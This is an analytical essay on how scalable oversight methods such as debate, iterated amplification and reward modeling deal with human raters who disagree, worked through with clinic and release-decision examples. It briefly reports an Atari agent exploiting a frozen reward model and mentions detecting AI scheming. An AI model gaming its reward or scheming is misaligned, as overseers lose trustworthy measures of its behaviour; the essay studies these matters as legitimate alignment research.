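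The theorem covers only cases in which the plan would end in "yes" more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. The simplest plan asks the oracle one question and returns its answer. If the question is whether the ibuprofen reply is acceptable, the correct result is "yes" when more than two-thirds of the raters accept the reply and "no" when fewer than a third do. If the raters are evenly split, as the two physicians were, the theorem doesn't apply and neither answer counts as correct.

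People answer questions only during training. After deployment, A's answer stands unless B objects, and both agents rely on what they have learned about human judgment. They therefore predict the share of the training raters who would agree.

### Changing the pool

Because the verifier can check only one step, A could misstate every probability by an amount too small to detect, and these errors might add up over a long plan. For example, a plan might ask 100 questions and end in "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If each answer is "yes" 99% of the time, the plan ends in "yes" 37% of the time, compared with 90% if each answer is "yes" 99.9% of the time.

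The theorem therefore applies only to plans that meet a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive the result is to the answers. A plan is K-Lipschitz at a given oracle if replacing that oracle with any other changes the plan's chance of ending in "yes" by less than K times the largest change on any single question. For the 100-question plan, K must be above 63. For a plan that asks one question and returns the answer, any K above 1 is enough.

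Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the condition to control the agents' errors, but it holds for any replacement oracle, including a different pool of raters. Suppose two companies hire different raters, and the share answering "yes" differs by at most g on every question. Then:

|P(plan ends in "yes" with pool 1) − P(plan ends in "yes" with pool 2)| < K × g

If the first pool gives a "yes" with probability above 2/3, the second does so with probability above 1/2 as long as K × g is at most 1/6. With K = 1, the two pools may differ by up to about 17 percentage points on every question. The limit on this difference is about 8 points with K = 2 and under 2 points with K = 10.

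Real pools can differ by much more than that. Suppose a plan has psychiatrists judge whether a reply marks the AI's limits clearly enough, the point that divided the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. Suppose also that strict psychiatrists always say no and lenient ones always say yes. The correct answer is then "yes" if three-quarters of the pool is lenient and "no" if three-quarters is strict. If the pool is evenly divided, there is no correct answer. The theorem holds for all three pools, so whoever hires the psychiatrists decides the result.

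### Twenty million answers

When B stops the debate, the verifier collects 192 × d² × ln 100 human answers about one step, where d is 150 × K, rounded up. That is about 20 million answers when K = 1 and about 80 million when K = 2.

The number is so large because the verifier has to be very exact. A loses if the measured share is off by 1/(4d) or more, which for K = 1 is a sixth of a percentage point. In the caffeine example, the measured share would have to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. By comparison, an opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points.

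The figure of 20 million answers is higher than necessary because the proof uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter textbook bound, would cut it to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, using a slightly different protocol with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those constants. The theorem matters because the number of answers does not grow with the length of the plan. Still, with the constants in the paper, a challenged debate saves human effort only on plans that call for more than 20 million judgments.

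The count also depends on treating every answer as a new random draw. To get 20 million answers, a company with 1,000 raters would have to ask each of them about the same study 20,000 times. The company would learn something from this repetition if raters often make mistakes. If they have settled opinions, asking each of them once gives the exact share who agree.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs a far smaller number, only about 20 queries when the input is a million bits long. Here the judge is a fixed procedure and each query reads one bit. One agent writes out the result of every operation in a computation, the other gives the address of one operation it disputes, and the judge checks that operation. For a computation of a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn the address and 3 more to check the operation.

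The two papers count different things. In the 2026 model, a bit has the same value every time the judge reads it, so there is no disagreement to measure as a share of raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem how the number of queries changes when some of them go to a person for a value judgment.

### A verdict that every rater rejects

Like the majority vote of a panel, a random oracle can return a result that nobody in the pool accepts. Suppose a clinic chain wants to know whether its standard replies about ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin are either all acceptable or all unacceptable. Its plan asks whether each reply is acceptable and returns "yes" if the three answers agree. All three replies name a dose. Some physicians accept any reply that names a dose, and the others reject any reply that does. Every physician would therefore judge the three replies alike, but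 the plan can return "no" if the oracle draws different physicians for different replies.

Any physician who worked through the plan alone would give three matching answers, and the plan would end in "yes". In the debate, each question goes to a new physician drawn at random from the pool. If the physicians are evenly divided, three acceptances and three rejections each have a 1/8 chance, so the answers agree only a quarter of the time. That is below one-third, so the correct result under the theorem is "no".

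| Physicians who accept / reject every dose | Chance that three draws agree | Result for the pool | Result for each physician alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | 25% | no | yes |
| 60% / 40% | 28% | no | yes |
| 75% / 25% | 44% | none | yes |
| 90% / 10% | 73% | yes | yes |

The plan meets the theorem's condition with K = 2. If the shares of "yes" answers to the three questions are 1/2 + a, 1/2 + b and 1/2 + c, the chance that all three answers agree is 1/4 + ab + ac + bc. When a, b and c all lie between −g and g, this chance differs from 1/4 by at most 3g². Since g is at most 1/2, 3g² is at most 1.5g, which is less than 2g. With the evenly divided pool, the debate therefore reliably returns an answer that every physician would call wrong.

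The guarantee survives pooling here only in the weaker sense, because the independent draws don't reflect the fact that a physician who accepts one dose accepts the others. If each physician saw all three replies and were asked only whether they met the same standard, everyone would say yes. As in the discursive dilemma, the result depends on whether the physicians are asked about the parts or the whole.

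A majority vote on each question helps only when one side is clearly larger. With a 60–40 split and 101 physicians drawn for each question, the majority accepts each reply about 98% of the time, and all three majorities agree about 94% of the time. With an even split, each majority is equally likely to accept or reject, and the chance that all three agree is still 25%.

### Judges in later proofs

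Prover-estimator debate deals with another weakness of debate, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest agent may break an easy question into parts so that one part must be false but neither agent can find out which. For example, a quick test can show both agents that a large number is not prime. A can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that no range contains a factor. B knows that one of these assertions is false but may need an impractical amount of computation to find it.

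In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B states a probability for each part. A earns a reward only by pointing out a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low, so A gets no reward if it can't find the false part either.

These probabilities describe B's uncertainty about a fact, unlike the shares in the caffeine example. The human oracle at the end returns one fixed yes or no. Its answer could vary without much harm at that step. A's reward there is the difference between the answer and B's probability, so the variation averages out over many debates. But the steps above it assume that each part has one correct answer, and an evenly divided pool of raters doesn't provide one.

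For an honest A to win, its argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those studies would produce a tie, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4.

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem. The corrected definition limits each part's individual error rate but allows errors to occur together in any pattern. This fits human judges, who often share mistakes, better than the 2023 model's assumption of independent answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) defend stability as a natural requirement when human judgments are fuzzy, because an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments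 deserves suspicion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. Systematic human error remains an open problem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second agent, so a single AI has to convince the verifier. This cannot work for all plans that consult a black box, because a plan's result may depend on every answer being right. They therefore require robustness, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers must not change the result. They suggest achieving this by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

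This works better when people are less evenly divided. If 100 people answer a question and split 60 to 40, nine changed answers can't overturn the majority, so the verifier can check just a sample. The sample size needed is roughly inversely proportional to the fraction of answers that may change. If they split 51 to 49, one changed answer produces a tie, so the verifier must check every answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a newer approach that lets the verifier rewind the AI and question it again, also treats human judgment as a function with hidden workings.

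*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is an exception because it treats the human as a fallible checker, not the standard of correctness. In one example, a person checks whether a conference schedule has conflicts. The person draws one requirement at random from a complete list, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, and the person executes a check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c × (1 − q). Each passed check divides a running score by that bound, and a failed check means rejection. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below δ.

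For a schedule with ten requirements, q is 0.9. If δ is 5%, a person who executes 99% of checks correctly needs 29 passes in a row to accept the schedule. When the schedule has no conflicts and the AI always answers adequately, this person is guaranteed to accept it at least 75% of the time. Someone who executes 90% of checks correctly needs 32 passes, and the guarantee falls to 3%. Both have at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, but the less careful checker may reject nearly all the true ones.

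In this model, a company can rotate its reviewers and keep the guarantee for each of them, as long as it sets c based on the least careful one. But the model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it leaves out disagreements over values.

### Writing the rule into the plan

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human oracle as a distribution over answers and assumes that the plan is safe when it runs on that oracle. The assumption covers both random noise and systematic error, so the plan has to ask enough people to be safe despite the noise. The plan also includes decisions about when to consult people and how to train them. Under this assumption, a rule for handling disagreement is part of the plan, and someone has to write it before the debate proof can begin.

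The fixed oracle of 2023 already allows such a rule, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not use it this way. A question to the oracle can name the person who should answer it. For the three standard replies, the plan could put all three questions to each of 100 named physicians, check whether each physician's answers are consistent with each other, and output "yes" if most physicians' answers are. Every physician's answers are consistent, so the contradiction disappears. A would write down all 300 answers, B would dispute one, and the verifier would ask one physician one question.

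This assumes that a physician answers the same way each time, so slips would again cause problems. The agents would also have to know how each physician would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that even their own model, which requires agents to know only the share of the pool that would give each answer, may overestimate how accurately AI systems can predict human judgment. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted individual judges' decisions poorly even when it had their profiles.

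## Iterated amplification: copies of one expert, or many different people

In debate, people judge arguments that AI systems have made. Iterated amplification, which OpenAI researchers proposed in the same year, puts a person in charge of the work. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to an AI, and combines the replies into an answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or score unaided, such as designing a transit system.

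### How the method works

H is a human expert and X is the AI in training. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. X answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes a final answer, and the researchers store the transcript.
2. A second model, H', learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H answers at the end.
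3. H' takes H's place and works with X on many more questions than H would have time for.
4. X learns from the resulting questions and answers to give the final answer directly, without subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can answer, and X learns from those results too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the behaviour of "an exponentially large team of copies of H". If H always asks three subquestions, a tree that goes ten levels below the original question contains 88,573 copies.

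No theorem supports iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person coordinating several copies of X, the AI being trained, can do at least slightly better than one copy. They compare this to running a human organisation, and think it should be easier because "we don't need to manage incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This is reasonable if X learned from one expert, but less so if it learned from a dozen experts who disagree.

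Their experiments could not test this, because they replaced H with a single hand-written algorithm, which also meant that no disagreement between experts could arise. One of the five tasks was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. For 40 shuffles, the algorithm asks where the item is after 20, and then where an item starting from there would be after another 20. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

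The algorithm could, however, return a question mark when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. A group of people could use the same symbol to mark a question they disagree on.

### One person called Hugh

Christiano had already described the ideal that amplification is meant to approximate, in a 2016 post that he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

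A commenter asked what ten levels of copies of Hugh could achieve if each had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of Hugh's work, all of it reflecting what Hugh cares about.

Hugh also appears in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by Christiano on the website Arbital. An AI called Arthur chooses whichever action it expects Hugh to rate most highly after considering it at length. Hugh may have powerful computers, the benefit of hindsight and many assistants. Different instances of Hugh may also confer about what Arthur is thinking, but the final rating is always Hugh's. In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano replaces Hugh with "the human operator" and notes that a formal version would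 still need to define "the operator".

Using one person gives the whole tree a single set of values. Christiano's best case is that the system reflects that person's enlightened judgment, at least if they are suitably prudent and wise. This gives no assurance to anyone who disagrees with that person. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the same ideal as a massive tree of humans, and says that whether it is aligned probably depends heavily "on the specific humans used". He mentions the risk that people in the tree follow a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. Disagreement between two careful people with different values is a separate problem, because neither has to be doing anything wrong.

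In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues explain how H might compare two transit designs. They say that combining the answers to its subquestions requires value judgments about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept, and they hope that X will learn these judgments along with everything else. One suggested subquestion is which groups of passengers each design would serve well or poorly. H therefore considers how the designs affect passengers, but the passengers have no say in how H weighs the answers.

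### What H' learns from several experts

Suppose a company hires several physicians to act as H. H' then learns from a mixture of their transcripts, and its behaviour depends partly on whether the transcripts identify their authors.

Suppose two physicians judge replies about ibuprofen. The first checks only whether the reply asks which tablets the patient takes, and rejects it if not. The second checks only the dose, and rejects the reply only if the dose is wrong. Both would reject a reply that gives the wrong dose and never asks about tablets. But a poorly trained H' might ask the first physician's question, learn that the reply never asks about tablets, and then apply the second physician's rule. Because H' never asked about the dose, nothing in the transcript shows that it is wrong, so H' accepts the reply.

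A well-trained H' would avoid this mistake, because only the first physician's transcripts begin with the question about tablets. But if both physicians ask the same subquestions and get the same answers, the transcript doesn't show which physician produced it. If they then reach opposite verdicts, H' can learn only how often each verdict occurs.

Even with a perfect H', a separate copy of X answers each subquestion, and X has learned from everyone's answers. A strict physician who asks whether a warning is clear enough may therefore get the verdict of a mostly lenient pool. If X picks answers at random in proportion to how common they were in training, the result resembles putting each subquestion to a person drawn at random from the pool. If X always gives the most common answer, it in effect decides each subquestion by majority vote, although nobody has written a voting rule.

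One remedy is to put the physician's name in the question and in every subquestion. H' and X could then learn to imitate each physician separately, and each tree would contain copies of only one person. This comes closer to Christiano's original idea, but the company would still need a rule for choosing between the final answers. It would also need enough transcripts from each physician. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more than the 24,000 calls of their most demanding experiment.

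Keeping the trees separate also loses one of the main benefits of asking several people, which is that they know different things. A physician who knows little about kidneys does not learn more by consulting 88,572 copies of himself, unless he could work out the missing knowledge.

### When the parts and the whole get different answers

Suppose three experts agree that a new AI model is safe to release if and only if its safety tests are valid and the results are good. Expert 1 thinks both conditions are met. Expert 2 thinks the tests are valid but the results are bad. Expert 3 thinks the results are good but the tests are invalid. Two of the three accept each condition, but two also reject the release. This is the discursive dilemma, which also arose in the physicians' votes on the ibuprofen reply.

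With amplification, the outcome depends on which subquestions H asks. The three statements are connected, so majority answers to any two of them settle the third:

| H asks the experts | Majority answers | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the tests valid? Are the results good? | yes, yes | The release is safe |
| Are the tests valid? Is the release safe? | yes, no | The results are bad |
| Are the results good? Is the release safe? | yes, no | The tests are invalid |

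Two of the three experts disagree with each conclusion, so whoever chooses the split decides whether the company releases the model, tries to improve it, or rewrites its tests. In amplification, that person is H, and later H'.

A better voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no rule always gives consistent group judgments on connected statements while meeting three undemanding conditions. The rule must work for any combination of views as long as each voter's own views are consistent, treat all voters alike, and decide each statement only from the votes on that statement, in the same way for every statement. Amplification comes close to building in the last condition, because the copy of X that answers one subquestion does not see what other copies have answered.

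One way out is to limit how people may disagree. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the problem disappears if the voters can stand in a line so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Physicians who differ only in strictness can line up this way, and the majority then always agrees with the physician in the middle. The three release experts can't, because Expert 1 is the only one who accepts the release and so would have to stand at one end, but then both of the others would need to stand next to him.

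Splitting a question into more parts makes the problem worse. Suppose a release must meet ten conditions, and a different tenth of the experts rejects each one. Every condition passes with 90% of the vote, yet every expert rejects the release. In general, if a share e of the experts rejects each of k parts, the share who reject at least one part is at most k × e. A majority is therefore sure to accept the whole only if k × e is below one half. With 20 parts, this guarantee requires that fewer than 2.5% of the experts reject each one.

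If the experts disagree about facts, there can still be good reasons to vote on the parts. Suppose each of three experts is right about each part 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The chance that the panel approves the release is then:

| The true state of affairs | Vote on each part | Vote on the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests valid, results good | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One of the two conditions fails | 16.9% | 11.4% |
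| Both conditions fail | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on the parts approves more of the safe releases but also more of the unsafe ones. A company that worries mainly about releasing a dangerous model might prefer a vote on the whole question, even though smaller questions are easier to answer. If the experts disagree about how good the results need to be, neither column is meaningful, because there is no correct answer for the panel to find.

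### Giving different people different parts

Several people can also divide the work so that no two of them answer the same question. The research organisation Ought explored this around 2019 under the name factored cognition, to find out whether many people who each think briefly can match one person who thinks for a long time. In its relay experiments, a programmer worked on a problem for about ten minutes and then passed the code and some notes to the next programmer. Programming problems suit this test because a program's output is either right or wrong, so differences in values hardly matter.

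OpenAI tried something similar in 2021 to train a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of summaries, until it had one summary of the book. Raters wrote or compared summaries at individual steps, so they did not have to read the whole book. A simple program divided the text, so the raters had no control over the split, but they could still disagree about what was worth keeping. If raters taught the model to drop a minor character from the first summaries, those judging the later ones would not know that the character existed.

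*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how often an AI answers multiple-choice questions correctly when no single person knows all the answers. Each possible answer is assigned to a different specialist. For a question with four possible diagnoses, a cardiologist might be responsible for one and an oncologist for another. The method picks one specialist at random and asks whether the diagnosis in their field is correct. A "no" rules out that option but doesn't reveal the right one.

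An AI that has the right answer never picks the option that the specialist rules out. An AI that is wrong picks it one time in K − 1, because every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

For example, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time on four-option questions is right about 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time. This estimator is unbiased, so it gives the true accuracy on average, but it needs more answers because ruling out one option is less informative than naming the right one. At 70% accuracy with four options, it takes about 3.9 answers that rule out an option to match the precision of one that names the right option. In a test on Japanese financial reports, the AI had to choose between 16 industries and was right only about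 20% of the time. By the same formula, it would take about 71 answers that rule out an industry to match one that names the right industry.

All this assumes specialists are right within their own fields. Suppose they fail to recognise a third of the cases in their field but never claim one outside it. With four options, a tenth of the "no" answers then rule out the correct option. If these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an AI that is right 70% of the time appears to be right only 52% of the time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers, and point to other estimators designed for such cases.

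No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the known correct ones, so disagreement could not arise here either. In practice, the method would hide disagreement more than settle it, because only one person judges each question and nobody learns what a colleague would have said. The method makes clear whose judgment prevails as long as the fields don't overlap. But fields can easily overlap. A heart specialist, a kidney specialist and a pharmacist could all claim the ibuprofen question. Yin and colleagues also say that nobody can define the labels reliably when the boundary of the truth becomes ambiguous, which excludes disagreements over values.

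### Experts who disagree about the parts

Bowkis and colleagues' objection to the single-overseer assumption also applies to amplification, because experts may disagree about the subtasks. In one of their examples, judging whether a new AI is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective, requires someone to decide how much an experiment on a different model applies to this one. A mistake here could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

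They still consider decomposition useful as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than the main task. They say it is an open question whether this is true of AI safety research.

Splitting a question into easier subtasks may not be enough on its own. Suppose an expert judges a hard question correctly 60% of the time and each of its ten parts correctly 90% of the time. If the final answer needs all ten parts to be right and the errors are independent, the expert succeeds only 35% of the time, which is worse than judging the question whole. A majority vote of three such experts on each part raises this to 75%, and a vote of eleven raises it to over 99%. Amplification with a single H would miss this advantage of having many people.

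But the calculation depends on errors being independent, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they are in safety research. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may fail. Bowkis and colleagues say existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such correlated judgments.

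They suggest testing new protocols on tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't, treating the experts' evaluation as the correct answer. This would show whether decomposition helps people who know less, but it leaves out the subtasks on which experts disagree. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results the AI has not seen, so that the results can show which expert was right. Neither test would work for the transit planner's question of which risks to accept, because people can know how a project turned out and still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking.

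## Reward modeling: one agent and one user, by stated scope

Amplification needs a person who can break a hard question into useful parts, while reward modeling only needs a person who can judge results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed the method as a way to build AI agents that act on their user's intentions. Unlike the 2018 papers on debate and amplification, this paper states that it covers only one agent serving one user.

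### How the method works

A video game keeps its own score, so a program can learn to play by trying moves and watching the score. Answering email or running a business has no such score. Leike and colleagues therefore divide the problem in two:

1. A reward model learns from the user's feedback how good an outcome is. The feedback may consist of comparisons, ratings or demonstrations.
2. An agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward from that model as it can.

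The agent and the reward model train at the same time, because an agent tends to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. In one experiment on an Atari game, researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward from the model kept rising while the agent's real score fell sharply.

The approach assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

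For outcomes too long or too technical for the user to judge alone, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which earlier agents help with the judging. The user trains agent A1 on a simple task, A1 helps the user judge the work of A2, A2 helps with A3, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user could have a helper that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and tracks how the characters develop. If errors stay bounded from one step to the next, Leike and colleagues think one could argue that the whole chain is aligned, much as a proof by induction extends a result from the first case to every later one.

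That argument holds only if the user is the same at every step. Suppose the physician who passed the ibuprofen reply trains A1 to report problems in draft replies. He doesn't mind if a reply fails to ask about the patient's tablets, so A1 learns not to report the omission. His colleague, who failed the ibuprofen reply for that omission, then uses A1's reports to judge hundreds of drafts by A2. She passes many that she would have failed on a close reading, so A2 learns the first physician's standard from her verdicts.

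Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate along the chain, and they suggest training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. In the clinic, such an agent would first need to know whose standard determines what counts as a mistake.

### What the paper sets aside

Leike and colleagues use the term "preference payload" for the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off the preferences of different users. They leave this question, and the question of when an agent should disobey, outside the paper's scope "despite their obvious importance". The paper therefore contains no aggregation rule, and the user's judgment prevails because there is only one user. Leike and colleagues also warn against reading their proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out.

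In the paper, the user both gives the feedback and receives the agent's help, but in the clinic, the physicians give the feedback and the patient receives the help.

Even the paper's own suggestions would need more than one person. For example, Leike and colleagues suggest labeling existing films so that reward models can learn from them. They estimate that labeling the roughly 500,000 hours of film in a large online database would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour. That is five million hours of work, or a year's work for about 2,500 people, who would disagree about some of the scenes.

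### Any one user, or any mixture of users

Leike and colleagues set the payload aside, but they claim that their approach is agnostic to the user's preferences, the ethical paradigm and the legal or social framework, "provided we can supply enough feedback". They add that the payload might affect how much feedback the method needs.

On one reading, the method works for any single user, whatever that user wants, and this is plausible on the paper's assumptions. Leike and colleagues support their ambition with a simple existence proof. If the set of all courses of behaviour that count as aligned is not empty, then some reward function leads an optimal agent to behave in a way that belongs to that set. An example is the function that rewards the agent if and only if its behaviour so far is in the set. The argument doesn't depend on what the set contains, so it works as well for a cautious user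 as for a reckless one. They also point out that, with unlimited data of the right kind, a model with enough capacity could learn the correct reward function by storing every answer in a table.

On the other reading, the method works for any mixture of users. The paper doesn't show this, and in the same existence proof, H may be empty if it must contain only behaviour that every user accepts. It is empty for the patient and the policy team, who disagree about naming a dose. To illustrate roughly, suppose each person accepts 80% of possible replies and their tastes are independent. Ten people would all accept only about 11% of the replies, and fifty people about one in 70,000. Real people's tastes overlap more than that, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that if humanity's values are whatever everyone's preferences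 have in common, the set is effectively empty.

A developer could define H differently, for example as the behaviour that most users accept. Then H is unlikely to be empty, and the proof holds again. But the developer has chosen an aggregation rule, and a different rule would give a different H.

Unlimited data doesn't resolve disagreement between judges either. The table of answers works if each question has one answer. When one psychiatrist rates a reply 4 and another rates it 2, the table needs a rule for which number to store, and in practice the training method supplies that rule. The first assumption, that a model can learn intentions accurately, has the same problem, because accuracy requires a definite set of intentions to compare the model with.

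Leike and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that shrinks with more data from uncertainty that doesn't, and suggest that an uncertain agent could defer to a human. Disagreement over values produces the second kind. Deferring works only after someone has decided which human the agent should ask.

The method might also work for many users separately. Leike and colleagues consider reward models that take instructions in ordinary language, and such a model could also take the user's identity as input. Each user would then have their own reward function, and the existence proof would apply to each. Separate reward functions suit a novelist who wants help with a plot, since other novelists lose nothing if the model follows her preferences, but they don't help when the people who disagree share one conversation, as in the clinic.

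### Why start with one person

One argument for the narrow scope is that nobody had solved the problem even for one person. Leike and colleagues compared learned rewards with the real scores in nine Atari games. The two matched well in some games, such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye. Each game has a single score that defines success, so disagreement over values can't explain the failures. A method that can't reliably learn the goal of a game like Breakout is not ready to learn from people who disagree, such as a divided panel of psychiatrists.

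In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defends a narrow definition for a similar reason. He calls an AI aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who buys H apples, wrongly believing that H prefers them to oranges, is still aligned. Christiano prefers this definition because broader ones include problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. He had in mind an AI's mistakes, including moral ones, but the same reasoning supports leaving conflicts between operators for later.

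Christiano's definition becomes hard to apply if H is a couple and one of them wants apples and the other oranges, because the assistant has no single wish to follow. Christiano calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he counts making it precise as part of the alignment problem. So if H can be a group, how to combine its members' wishes comes back into the part he considers urgent. Someone who wants to keep that question out has to say that H is whoever has the authority to instruct the AI, and that deciding who has it is a separate matter.

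Another argument for starting with one person is that a solution for one may be a component of a solution for many. A commenter on a 2020 post by Critch, a researcher who has argued for more work on the many-person case, thought that solving the problem for one person and one AI would leave some "default" ways of approaching the case of many people and many AIs. For example, an institution could act as the user. If the clinic chain has a committee that settles disputed replies, the reward model can learn from the committee's rulings without data on how its members voted.

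Another argument is that combining preferences is a political task, not an engineering one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous AI systems fail, describes conflicts between developers, operators and users as "not purely technical", because resolving them means choosing whose interests take precedence. Engineers have no special authority to make that choice, but they often make it anyway when they decide how to train on conflicting feedback. Leaving the matter to politics therefore works only if the political decision comes first and engineers can implement it.

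### Whether the hard part comes first

Few AI systems serve only one person or all of humanity. In between are families, companies, armies and clinics, whose members have partly conflicting interests. Critics of the one-person approach point out that choosing who in such a group gives the feedback amounts to choosing who controls the system, which may then look badly misaligned to everyone else.

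One reply is that an AI aligned with one arbitrary person would probably still be better for everyone than a powerful AI aligned with nobody. The patient and the policy team disagree about whether the assistant should name a dose, but neither wants it to recommend a fatal one. When the aim is to avoid outcomes that bad, everyone accepts a wide range of behaviour, and learning to stay within that range may be most of the task. This is a good argument for putting safety from catastrophe first, but it gives much less reason to expect the method to extend to ordinary disagreements, where the range everyone accepts is narrow.

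The two sides disagree partly about difficulty. People who favour starting with one person usually accept that serving a group is harder, but they claim that extending a working method from an individual to a group is a smaller step than making it work for the individual. Their critics think it may be a larger step, because learning can't create a common interest that a group doesn't have.

Critch and Krueger (2020) object to this scope in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Krueger was also the second author of the reward modeling paper. *ARCHES* sorts cases by the number of people and then the number of AI systems, from single/single, where one person delegates to one system, to multi/multi. Critch and Krueger accept that the single/single case is conceptually simpler and still hard, but they expect that it won't last, because once a method lets one person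 direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control. The system's creators may also disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected it to work and so never discussed the question. Others will buy copies or build their own.

Critch and Krueger take seriously the optimistic reply that people may be able to coordinate their use of single/single systems through ordinary politics, as they did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. As a pessimistic example, they cite the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had planned. They don't claim to know which example is the better guide, and they conclude that researchers should work on the technical problems of the multi/multi case in advance. The two examples also differ in speed, since the treaty came 14 years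 after scientists discovered the damage and the crash was over within an afternoon.

They also bear on whether an institution can act as the user. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and internally agreed enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. They call it an open research question when institutions meet this condition. The clinic's committee would not qualify if its rulings depended on which members were present, or if it approved every part of a reply and then rejected the whole.

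### Why learning each person's preferences is not enough

Suppose reward modeling succeeds completely for individuals, so that a developer has an accurate model of what each person wants. The obvious next step is to add the models up. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, examine the theoretical argument for doing so, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that every person, and the AI, satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so that a utility function U can represent the preferences of each. Assume also that the AI prefers x to y whenever every person does. Harsanyi's theorem then says that the AI's utility must be a weighted sum:

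U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a person who might turn out to be anyone should count everyone equally. But equal weights are meaningful only if units of utility are comparable between people, and the axioms don't establish that they are.

Suppose the patient's utility is 3 points higher if the reply names a dose, and the policy team's is 2 points higher if it doesn't. With equal weights, the sum favours naming the dose by 1 point. Doubling every number on the policy team's scale wouldn't change any of the team's choices, even between gambles, so no feedback from the team could distinguish the two scales. Yet the sum would then favour leaving the dose out by 1 point. Even unlimited feedback from every individual therefore can't determine the group's answer until someone decides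 how to compare the scales.

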